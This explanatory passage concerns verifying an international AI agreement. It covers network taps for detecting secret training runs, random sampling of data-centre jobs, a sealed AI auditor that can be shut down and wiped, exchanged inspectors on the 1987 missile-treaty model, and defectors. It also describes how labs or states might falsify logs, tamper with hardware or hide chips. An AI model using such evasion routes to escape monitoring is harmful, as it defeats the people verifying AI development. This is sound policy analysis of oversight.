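Within one country, an evaluator embedded in a lab can read its logs. A foreign evaluator also has to consider that the host government may be helping the lab falsify them. AI Futures Project thinks software checks, such as cryptographic proofs of which program a computer ran, might be enough to hold a company to the rules. But a state could tamper with the hardware, so an international agreement would need physical devices as well.

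One such device is a network tap, which records the traffic between servers. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips answering customers' queries, so a tap can help inspectors spot a secret training run. It is much less useful for checking compliance with a waiting period, because an agent planning an experiment looks like a chatbot answering a customer, since both are models producing text.

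Inspectors would have to see what some of the jobs were. If 2% of a data centre's jobs broke the rule and inspectors examined 200 at random, they would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200) of finding at least one violation. But the jobs may contain the lab's most valuable secrets. An AI auditor could read them on a sealed machine and report only whether they complied. AI Futures Project points out that people can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory afterwards, which they can't do with a human inspector. Both governments would still have to trust the same auditor.

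Inspectors also can't use a random sample to learn about chips they don't know exist, and the owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to declare them. Fist and colleagues want intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power without the other country's help. The verification cluster they propose would let engineers test other methods before anyone needs them.

Countries could also exchange evaluators. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams could check what left the factory without learning everything that happened inside. A lab can send a model out over a network, so AI evaluators would have to work inside, where they could question staff and notice results that the declared projects don't explain.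 Each government would suspect the other's evaluators of spying and try to keep them away from its best work.

Defectors can reveal sites that inspectors never visit. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Western governments learned its scale largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. An offer of asylum, an income and safety for relatives might persuade an AI engineer to come forward sooner, though China's travel limits would make leaving harder.

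Defectors can also lie. An Iraqi known as Curveball invented mobile germ laboratories that the United States cited in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. An AI agreement would therefore need to let inspectors check a defector's claims by visiting the named site before the lab could move the work elsewhere.
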